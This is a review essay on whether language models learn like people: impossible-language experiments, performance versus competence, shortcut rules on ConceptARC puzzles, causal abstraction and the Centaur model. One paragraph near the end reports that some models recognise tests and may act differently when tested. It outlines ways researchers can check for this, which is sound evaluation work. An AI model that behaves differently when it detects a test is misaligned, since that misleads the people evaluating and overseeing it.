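English questions illustrate why linguists think people don't use counting rules. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, a speaker moves the third word to the front. In "The dog in the corner will bark", the speaker moves the sixth word, and in "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", the eighth, which is the second "will". Always moving the last "will" doesn't work either, because "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark" becomes "Will the dog in the corner chase the dog that will bark?" The rule that works is to move the "will" that follows the whole subject, which is a phrase that can be any length.

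Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, points out that rules based on phrases, or constituents, are found throughout human languages, while no known human language has a rule that can only be stated by counting. The experiment with markers doesn't test this contrast, because it compares a language whose marker stands four words after the verb with a control whose marker stands right next to the verb. The result may therefore show only that networks connect neighbouring words more easily than distant ones. The parts of English grammar that depend on phrases, such as the agreement between "gift" and "wins" in "The gift from the men wins", are the same in both languages.

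Hunter proposes a better control, in which the marker comes at the end of the verb's object:

| Marker placed by counting | Marker placed by phrase |
|---|---|
| She paint the old wooden fence S | She paint the old wooden fence S |
| She paint the fence without help S | She paint the fence S without help |
| She paint it before her guests S arrive | She paint it S before her guests arrive |

If networks learned the language on the right more easily, they would share the preference that linguists attribute to people. If they learned both equally well, Chomsky's charge would hold for this kind of rule, regardless of how well they learn shuffled sentences. Researchers would have to choose sentences so that the marker is, on average, equally far from the verb in both languages, or distance would again be a confound. They should also test networks on minimal pairs that differ in the marker's position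 instead of measuring the marker's surprisal, because even a perfect learner would often fail to predict where the object ends. For example, a listener who hears "She paint the fence" can't know whether "that is broken" will follow.

Hunter acknowledges that the comparison is hard to set up because linguists disagree about what counts as the object in phrases such as "look up the number". In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) accept Hunter's languages as new candidates for testing and ask which kinds of model would show the asymmetry.

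### Conflicting results in other languages

To test whether the preference for real over altered text is peculiar to English, Yang and colleagues repeated the shuffling and reversal experiments in 12 languages, using about a million sentences available in all of them. In 11 languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than every altered version at every point they measured. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity than the real version, but the difference was not significant. In French, Italian and Portuguese, some of the differences faded as training went on.

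They then compared real and altered versions across languages. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three, so no single perplexity threshold separated the possible languages from the impossible ones. A simple classifier given only the perplexities reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 means perfect separation.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no consistent preference even within languages. They trained GPT-2 networks on Wikipedia text in nine languages, each altered in six ways, and compared average perplexity over the course of training. The real language had lower average perplexity in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance (p = 0.892). The perplexity curves for the real and altered versions were often almost identical. Perplexity also varied more between real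 languages than between versions of the same language.

The total combines rules with very different results. When Ziv and colleagues swapped neighbouring words throughout the sentence, the real language did better in eight of nine cases. When they reversed the whole sentence, or swapped only its first and third words, it did better in two of nine. Swapping two words leaves most of a sentence intact, so one would expect the difference to be tiny and its direction to be largely chance. They also appear to have trained only one network per version, since they report about 81 hours of computing for 81 versions at roughly an hour each. Without results from more random seeds, it is unclear whether a small gap is real.

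Ziv and colleagues list several differences from the earlier studies that might explain the conflict, including the amount of text, the training settings and how text is split into tokens. They don't expect the splitting to matter for comparisons within a language, but it could. Kallini's and Yang's teams shuffled pieces of words, so the "he" and "lf" of "bookshelf" could end up far from "books". The end of a word is usually easy to predict from its beginning, but shuffling the pieces makes this harder. Ziv's team split text at spaces and so moved whole words. Some of the difficulty of the shuffled languages in the earlier studies may therefore have come from broken words rather than unnatural grammar.

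Repeating Kallini's experiment with whole words, and changing nothing else, would show how much this matters. Researchers could then change the other settings one by one. Ziv and colleagues argue that a real preference shouldn't depend on such details. That is fair if the preference is supposed to explain why some languages don't exist, but a contrary result from a single set-up doesn't show which details are responsible.

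### More random, or harder for this learner

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that models struggle only with languages that are more random or complex than English. In their view, any learner would struggle with those languages, so the failures don't show whether models are biased towards human language. They take the models' success with the other impossible languages as proof that the models are inadequate as models of human language.

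For random shuffling they are clearly right. Nine different tokens can stand in 362,880 orders. If English word order followed entirely from the choice of words, shuffling a nine-token sentence at random would add

log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5 bits

of surprisal, or about 2 bits per token, even for a perfect learner. That would multiply the perplexity by about four. The real increase is smaller, because English speakers have some choice of word order too, but no learner could avoid it.

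The argument doesn't work for rules that can be undone. If every altered sentence corresponds to exactly one original, a perfect learner would give both the same probability, so the perplexity would be the same. Full reversal, local shuffling and counting can all be undone. A gap between such a language and its control must therefore come from the learner, not from randomness in the text. The shuffles that depend on sentence length can also be undone, but a network has to learn a separate arbitrary order for each length, so Bowers and Mitchell can still object that the language is more complex.

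An experiment could hold complexity constant by comparing two languages, both made by cutting sentences into chunks and rearranging the chunks by a fixed list of orders. The chunks would be phrases in the first language, while the second would have chunks of the same lengths but with cuts inside phrases. Both languages would need the same number of arbitrary orders, so an advantage for the first would show that networks benefit from intact phrases.

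Bowers and Mitchell also write that Kallini and colleagues found only two languages harder than English and several others almost as easy. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, reply that every altered version was harder. Futrell and Mahowald had both worked on the Kallini study, and Bowers and Mitchell had carried out the 2020 one. Every altered version was indeed harder, but many of the differences were small, as Bowers and Mitchell say. The networks therefore did not learn the altered versions "equally well", but a slight delay in learning is much weaker than the limit Chomsky has in mind.

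### Comparing one language with another

Perplexity is calculated from the average surprisal per token, so it depends on how the software divides the text. Suppose two networks give a sentence and its translation the same total surprisal, 60 bits. If the sentence is 10 tokens long in the first language, the average is 6 bits and the perplexity is 64. If it is 15 tokens long in the second, the average is 4 bits and the perplexity is 16. The second language looks far easier, although both networks predicted the sentence equally well.

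This weakens the finding that Russian is "harder" than shuffled English, though it doesn't affect a comparison between English and reversed English, which have the same tokens. Yang and colleagues checked whether languages with more tokens per word had higher perplexity, and found a moderate correlation that was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). With only 11 languages, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Since their sentences are translations of each other, it would be better to compare the total surprisal of each sentence. If real Russian were still harder than shuffled English by that measure, tokenization would not explain the overlap between possible and impossible languages.

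Perplexity can also fall because the researchers have made the language more regular. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues rearranged only the noun phrases in four languages, so that determiners, numerals, adjectives and nouns always came in one fixed order. Two of the five orders they tested are not the normal order of any known language. All five gave lower perplexity than the natural text, though only the differences in English were significant. A fixed order is easier to predict because it removes exceptions such as "a beautiful five days".

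The researchers therefore added a test with pairs of sentences, one in the natural order and one in the altered order. Each network should prefer the order it was trained on. In all four languages, networks trained on either of the two unknown orders did so less reliably than networks trained on natural text. In English and Chinese, however, the same was true of the three orders that do exist, so the test doesn't clearly single out the unknown ones. The two measures in *Anything Goes?* thus give conflicting results for the same networks. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2026) reports a similar split for altered English and Japanese, which networks learned more slowly than the originals but eventually handled about as well on some measures.

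The probability a model gives a sentence depends on more than grammar. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested eight models and found that nonsense such as "a glass of cold laptops" had higher surprisal than ungrammatical phrases such as "a glass of water cold". High surprisal alone therefore doesn't show that a sentence breaks a rule of grammar. But "laptops" is an unlikely word after "a glass of cold", whereas the ungrammatical phrase only reorders the words of the correct one. The result is a good reason to compare sentences that use the same words, and it doesn't count against studies that already do.

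### What people can't learn

All these experiments assume that the altered languages are impossible for people. Raising a child on one to test this would be unethical, so the direct evidence comes from adults. Mitchell and Bowers describe two studies. In one, from 1993, Smith and colleagues taught an invented language to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages, and to a group of ordinary adults. Nobody mastered a rule that marked emphasis on the third word of the sentence. The ordinary adults, though not Christopher, eventually learned to negate a sentence by reversing subject and verb.

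In 2003, Musso and colleagues taught German speakers Italian and Japanese with some invented rules mixed in, such as placing the negation after the third word. The learners mastered both kinds of rule but responded faster with the real ones. Learning the real rules was correlated with more activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, while success with the invented rules was correlated with less.

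Futrell and Mahowald use this study to defend the models, arguing that if people can learn a counting rule about as accurately as a real one, it makes no sense to require a model to fail at it. Hunter would answer that adults can work out an artificial rule as they would a puzzle, using abilities that children don't use when learning to speak. On that view, final accuracy is weak evidence about either people or networks, and researchers should compare how easily each learns counting rules and phrase rules.

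Researchers could teach adults small versions of Hunter's two languages and train networks on the same sentences. The adults would already speak a language full of phrase rules, so the networks should first train on that language. If both groups found the phrase rule easier by a similar margin, the networks would be a reasonable model of adult learning. The result would not show what children are born with, since both groups might have acquired the preference from their first language.

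Kallini and Potts want researchers to use mismatches between models and people to improve the models, rather than require a match from the start. For example, limiting a model's memory for earlier words might strengthen its preference for local connections. They also think learning a language is a matter of degree, for people as well as models. Ziv and colleagues, by contrast, reserve the word "impossible" for languages that violate an innate bias specific to language. There may be other reasons why no people speak a language, such as history or the needs of communication, and a model's difficulty learning it would then not be evidence about universal grammar.

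One reason no people speak these languages could be that speakers can't pass them on. In *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) trained GPT-2-style networks on altered English and tested them with BLiMP's minimal pairs. The networks' sensitivity to grammar declined only gradually as related words moved further apart. They did much worse at writing sentences, producing far fewer good ones at longer lengths.

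To test whether this would make a language disappear, researchers could train a second network on sentences the first one generated, a third on the second's, and so on. If altered English became incoherent or drifted back towards a natural order within a few generations while ordinary English survived, poor transmission could explain why nobody speaks such a language. That result wouldn't confirm Chomsky's explanation, which, as Hunter understands it, is that no child would develop an impossible language in the first place, rather than that children would fail to pass it on.

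## What behaviour can and cannot show about mechanism

The networks trained on altered English judged sentences better than they wrote them, so anyone who saw only their writing would have underestimated what they had learned. Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance, what a subject does on a test, from competence, the capacity the test is meant to reveal. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with two students, one who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. Concluding that the first knows the material is over-attribution, and concluding that the second does not is under-attribution. Even when a student passes without cheating, the result does not show how the student reached the answers.

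### Failures that don't mean incapacity

In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe the test in which a moving container distracted the dogs. A researcher hides a treat in a container, moves the container to a place the dog can't see, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. To find the treat, the dog has to work out where it is, but it also has to stop following the container.

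They compare this with the trouble language models had adding large numbers. Suppose a model's software splits numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. It splits 12345 into 123 and 45 but leaves 678 whole, so the final 5 is second in its group and the final 8 is third, although both are ones digits. Splitting from the right gives 12 and 345, which lines up with 678, and the model may then add much better.

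In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish performance from competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies his argument to false-belief tests, which ask where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. A child may fail because she misunderstands the question. A language model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may fail because it can't reply in the required format, even if it assigns a higher probability to the right ending of the story than to the wrong one. Comparisons can also be uneven because people often get instructions and practice trials, while models get only the question.

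Minimal pairs avoid some of these problems because they use a model's probabilities instead of requiring it to answer a question. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cites a 2024 study by Hu and Frank. Several small models in the study assigned higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, but did badly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical.

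Anyone can blame a model's failure on the test, so that explanation needs evidence too. The evidence for arithmetic is good because researchers changed the suspected obstacle and scores rose. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two endings gives weaker evidence, because choosing the right ending is easier than producing it, and a model that can only choose has shown a more limited ability.

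### Right answers from unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found signs of both over-attribution and under-attribution in the same experiment. The experiment used 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Three models from 2025 received the grids either as pictures or as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour. The models had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words.

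The researchers then judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended, an unintended rule that also fitted the examples, or wrong. The models could write and run programs while they worked. All figures are percentages.

| | Numbers: correct grids | Numbers: correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Pictures: correct grids | Pictures: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
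| o3 | 75.6 | 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 27 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

The second column gives a share of the correct grids, and the others give shares of all the puzzles. People, who worked from pictures, got 73% of the grids right, and about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. When o3 received the puzzles as numbers, it matched people's accuracy on the grids but relied on unintended or wrong rules more often.

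In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude instead proposed finding the numbers that occurred least often and taking the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of the numbers that happened to stand for the colours. With a different numbering, Claude's rule could fail even though the intended rule would still work. Beger and colleagues report preliminary experiments on two related collections which suggest that models depend on the usual numbering.

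With pictures, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. All three stated it more often than they produced the right grid, partly because they had trouble working out the grid's size.

These conclusions assume that the stated rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles. The grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, which is encouraging, but a model could also choose a grid in some other way and then find a rule that fits it. The human figure is also uncertain, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct grids and had no records of the rules behind their wrong ones.

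### Same outputs from different computations

Many computations can produce the same answers, so we can't tell from a learner's answers alone which one it uses. Philosophers call this underdetermination. For example, two tiny networks might each receive two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1. Each network should output 1 if the numbers differ and 0 if they match.

First network: h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), output = h₁ + h₂

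Second network: h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

The first network subtracts each input from the other. The second counts how many inputs are 1 and corrects the total when both are. The last two columns show what happens if a researcher switches off h₂.

| a, b | Output of both networks | First without h₂ | Second without h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
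| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The intervention distinguishes the two networks. In this case, a transfer test would too. If a and b are both 2, the first network outputs 0, which is correct for matching numbers, but the second outputs −2.

Sometimes there are no more inputs to test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two circuits that judge whether two pairs of bits show the same relation.

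| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | B₁: does the first pair match? | D₁: does the first pair match? |
| Step 2 | B₂: does the second pair match? | D₂: work out the final answer from all four items |
| Output | Yes if B₁ and B₂ agree | Copy D₂ |

The circuits agree on all 16 possible inputs, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. But flipping B₁ changes the first circuit's answer, while flipping D₁ does not change the second's.

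People and language models can receive far more than 16 different inputs, so researchers can always try another transfer test, and each test may rule out some explanations. Behaviour is therefore worth studying, but a high score on one test is weak evidence for any particular mechanism because other mechanisms could produce the same score.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A separate network drew each picture, taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre as input and giving the pixel's colour as output. A visitor picked a favourite from 15 pictures, and the program randomly changed that picture's network to create the next 15.

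Kumar and colleagues took one of these networks, which produced an image of a skull, and rewrote it with ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to produce the same colour at every pixel, and the two images look identical.

Because the input is a position, the activity of any unit across all positions also forms a picture. In the bred network, these pictures are symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and different units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, they are irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the face match only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could make the mouth taller or the skull wink, while in the trained network it distorted the whole picture.

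Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal activity a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles the left and right sides separately, even though one set of features would work for both, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

The trained network might have orderly features but spread each of them over many units, so that looking at one unit at a time would miss them. To check for this, the researchers also looked at combinations of units and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still showed little order, and the bred network's skull still varied in meaningful ways.

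The experiment shows that networks can produce nearly identical outputs through very different computations, but it does not show which part of the breeding process made the difference. Visitors chose pictures they liked from among slightly altered ones, which may have favoured networks in which small changes gave recognisable results. If so, Kumar and colleagues' test of changing single weights measures something close to what the bred network was selected for.

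Later work shows that gradient descent doesn't have to produce such disorder. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find orderly solutions for a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. They trained a helper network to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity, and penalised the main network when the reconstruction was poor. The main network drew nearly identical butterflies with and without the helper, but its internal activity was more regular with the helper.

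In another test of the method, a transformer learned division modulo 97. With the helper, it typically needed about a twelfth as many training steps to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems, not counting the computation used to train the helper. The result suggests that internal organisation can affect how quickly a network learns to generalise, though the penalty might also have helped in some other way.

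It is much less clear whether large language models have fractured representations. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3, from 2020, given three attempts at each question, always added three pencils, two pens and four erasers correctly, but always answered 10 instead of 9 for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They take this as evidence that it had separate mechanisms for adding different things. A single mechanism that some words disrupt would give the same result, and one pair of questions is too little evidence to choose between them.

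### Predicting people's choices

Underdetermination is also central to a dispute over Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychological experiments. In 2025 Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion weights, on written descriptions of 160 experiments. The descriptions included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

Binz and colleagues argue that psychology has many models that each explain one kind of task, and that a unified theory requires a model that can predict behaviour in any kind of task. Their model, Centaur, predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did, and its predictions held up when some features of the experiments changed. Its internal activity also became more similar to people's brain activity after fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning used only people's choices.

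Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, praise the data collection and note that the published Centaur article claims less than an earlier draft, which presented Centaur as a unified model of cognition. They mainly object that a theory of the mind has to specify mechanisms and Centaur specifies none. A theory should also rule some things out. No serious theory of memory allows events to become easier to remember as time passes, but they expect that Centaur could learn to predict people whose memories worked that way just as well as it predicts real people.

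This objection resembles Chomsky's complaint that a language model fits possible and impossible languages alike, and researchers can test it in the same way. They could fine-tune one copy of Llama on real choices and another on choices from invented people with impossible memories, then compare how much data each copy needs. If the real choices were no easier to learn, researchers could learn little from Centaur's success about what is special to human minds.

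Binz and colleagues made Centaur by freezing Llama's own weights and training only a small number of extra ones, so Orr and colleagues' count of 7,000 weights for every recorded choice overstates how freely Centaur could fit the data. A better criticism is that people did the original experiments, some with pictures and time limits, while Centaur read descriptions of them.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to using a theory of human thinking to explain a machine's answers just because they match people's answers, which they call the ascription fallacy. They tested language models that, unlike Centaur, had not been fine-tuned on human choices, using a task in which people learn from rewards over two successive choices. Given only information about the task, these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of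 the differences were not statistically significant. Models without this fine-tuning also matched brain activity well.

These results show that a good fit on this task doesn't require Centaur's special training, but not that Centaur works differently from people, since the other language models might share its mechanism. The similarity to brain activity doesn't show whether Centaur works like people either, because two systems can have similar patterns of activity on the same task without computing the answer in the same way.

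The critics are right that prediction alone doesn't explain how people choose, but Centaur could still help psychologists find an explanation. If it predicts choices that an existing theory gets wrong, those choices follow some regularity that the theory doesn't capture.

### The same standard for people and machines

Morgan's canon favours explanations that attribute less sophisticated abilities to a learner, so it favours explaining a network's behaviour by a shortcut. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that critics often compare machines with an idealised picture of people, and so hold machines to standards that people would fail. He calls this mistake anthropofabulation.

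Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the charge in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. They gave 117 people questions from nine collections used to test AI on matters such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs. People agreed with the answers labelled correct 69.7% of the time. One collection labels the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive, so a model that answered as people do would have lost points.

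The 69.7% figure counts individual answers, so the majority may have agreed with the official answers more often. The questions were also mostly matters of judgement, and the result doesn't apply to arithmetic or logic.

Researchers can also apply a double standard when they explain the failures of people and networks. Few people understand "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" when they first hear it, although it is grammatical. (The dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died.) Linguists usually blame limited memory rather than conclude that people lack the rule. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the same explanation may apply to some of the failures of networks on long inputs.

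The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument about the burden of proof. Researchers begin a statistical test by assuming there is no effect, because they know from the experiment's design how much results would vary without one. Nothing similar justifies assuming from the start that an animal has only learned an association. Someone who prefers that explanation has to give reasons for it, such as independent evidence or better predictions.

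Both warnings are reasonable, and researchers can heed both by giving people the same test in the same form. If people fail it too, a network's failure doesn't show whether it has the human ability being tested. The comparison in the ConceptARC study was unequal by this standard, because people saw colours and the models did well mainly when given numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use the same shortcuts if they worked from numbers. They reply that others had cited high scores on the numerical version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and the models' shortcuts weaken that claim whatever people would do.

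### Testing a proposed algorithm

Looking inside a network can separate explanations that its answers can't. Causal abstraction, which Lepori and colleagues used on vision transformers, is a way to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. For the task with two pairs, the procedure has four steps:

1. Propose an algorithm, such as the first circuit above, which works out B₁ (does the first pair match?) and B₂ (does the second?) and then compares them.
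2. Choose the parts of the network's activity that might hold B₁ and B₂.
3. Run the network on one problem and record the activity that might hold B₁. Then run it on another problem, with the recorded activity in place of its own.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer after the same swap, and check whether the network gives that answer. Repeat this for many pairs of problems.

A small network adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues wrote by hand shows how this works. It receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and computes

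p = |x₁ − x₂| and q = |x₃ − x₄|

output = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99 · (p + q))

An output of 0 means that the two pairs show the same relation. For the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 5), p is 0, q is 3 and the output is 0.03, so the network correctly answers that the relations differ. If we replace this p with the p from another problem, whose first pair was (4, 7), p becomes 3 and the output becomes 0.

The algorithm predicts the same change. The swap turns B₁ from "match" to "no match", and since the second pair doesn't match either, the two pairs now have the same relation. If the units behind p had played no part in producing the answer, the swap would not have changed it.

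A trained network seldom stores each variable in separate units. One unit might carry B₁ + B₂ and another B₁ − B₂. B₁ is then half the sum of the two units, and B₂ is half their difference, so a researcher can replace B₁ alone by changing both units together. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned the task with two pairs. Its units could not be divided into a group for B₁ and a group for B₂, but after a rotation, which combines the units into similar sums and differences, the swaps gave the results the algorithm predicts.

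The network therefore seems to have learned to judge each pair and then compare the judgements, which is the algorithm psychologists had proposed for people. The swaps show that the network used these judgements, which a linear probe could not have shown. The interventions on rank in transitive inference provided the same kind of evidence.

Such internal evidence can also explain mistakes. If a network's activity for B₂ is in the "match" state when the second pair doesn't match, and the network then answers wrongly, the researcher knows at which step the error arose.

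### How much freedom the mapping has

If researchers can map an algorithm onto a network in any way they like, they can find almost any algorithm in it. The second circuit above never separately computes whether the second pair matches. However, the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree, so a researcher could define B₂ as "D₁ and D₂ agree" and find the first circuit's algorithm in the second circuit. The required interventions are strange, though, because to give B₁ a new value, the researcher has to replace D₂'s rule, not just its value.

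In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that if a network solves a task, is large enough and loses almost no information between its layers, then for any algorithm for that task, there is a mapping under which the network implements it. Such mappings are very complicated, and they had trouble finding them in practice despite having proved that the mappings exist.

Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because a researcher can use the mapping to control it. But they deny that this is always a good explanation. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by the proposed algorithm, we expect her to manage pairs of arrows too. A complicated mapping that fits only the known inputs gives us no reason to expect the same of a network.

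Most researchers therefore allow only linear mappings, such as the rotation above. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found this way helped predict how a language model would handle new versions of a task, for example when prices appeared in Turkish lira. But some small recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no linear mapping captures. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

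Because the mapping is flexible, it needs the same controls as a probe. Researchers should fit it on some problems, test it on others, and run the same search for a rival algorithm. If the search succeeds equally well for both algorithms, its success is not evidence for either.

Even a convincing result is evidence only about the network. Nobody can swap B₁ in a child's brain, so claims that people and networks share a mechanism still depend on behavioural evidence from people, including their errors and response times.

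### Models that have read the experiments

Unlike the pigeons in Reynolds's triangle experiment, language models train on text that describes many classic experiments and their results. Researchers call it contamination when the test questions themselves were in the training text. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati uses the term approximate retrieval for a less obvious problem, in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training text.

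The usual remedy is to change the questions. Mitchell describes a test in which the solver sees "abc" change to "abd" and has to make the same change to "pqrs". GPT-3 had done as well as people on such problems. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then made up alphabets with some letters in a different order, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse.

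This makes it unlikely that the models had a general ability to solve such problems, but the models are old, and keeping track of a new alphabet makes the task harder. Familiarity can also lower a score, because a model may give the usual answer to a famous problem even when the problem has been changed to make that answer wrong.

Contamination could also matter for Centaur. Llama's training text probably included reports of some of the experiments or similar ones, so the model may have learned the typical findings before it was trained on any of the participants' choices.

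Some current models can also recognise when they are being tested, and sometimes mention this in their written reasoning. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are misleading evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers can check for this confound by giving the model the same task once as a test and once as an ordinary request, then comparing the results. They can also look for internal activity that distinguishes the two forms and suppress it, using suppression of a random pattern of the same size as a control.

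### Proposals for better tests

Mitchell recommends six principles, most of which come from research on animals and infants:

1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human traits in animals and machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the test to find out whether success carries over.
4. Ask what mechanism lies behind the performance.
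5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study the failures, and value negative results.

Her example for the second principle is a 2007 study in which infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others.

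In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, but not in the other scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants' preference switched too, and when the climber bounced in both, the infants showed no preference. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made it harder to see what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a much larger study by 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks this kind of exchange is essential and far too rare in AI research, where conferences tend to dismiss repeated experiments as lacking novelty.

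For the sixth principle, she cites a study of GPT-4's errors. The model made more mistakes when the correct answer was unlikely text, even on tasks otherwise equivalent to ones with likelier answers. This pattern reflects the model's training to predict the next word, and an overall score would not have revealed it.

Voudouris and colleagues similarly propose that researchers systematically vary the conditions of a test until they find the source of a failure, design tests that rule out other explanations of a success, and look for differences between machines, people and animals as well as similarities. They add that the right explanation may be one that would never apply to a person. In an arithmetic test, for example, a model might split 12345 into 123 and 45, which isn't a concern when testing children.
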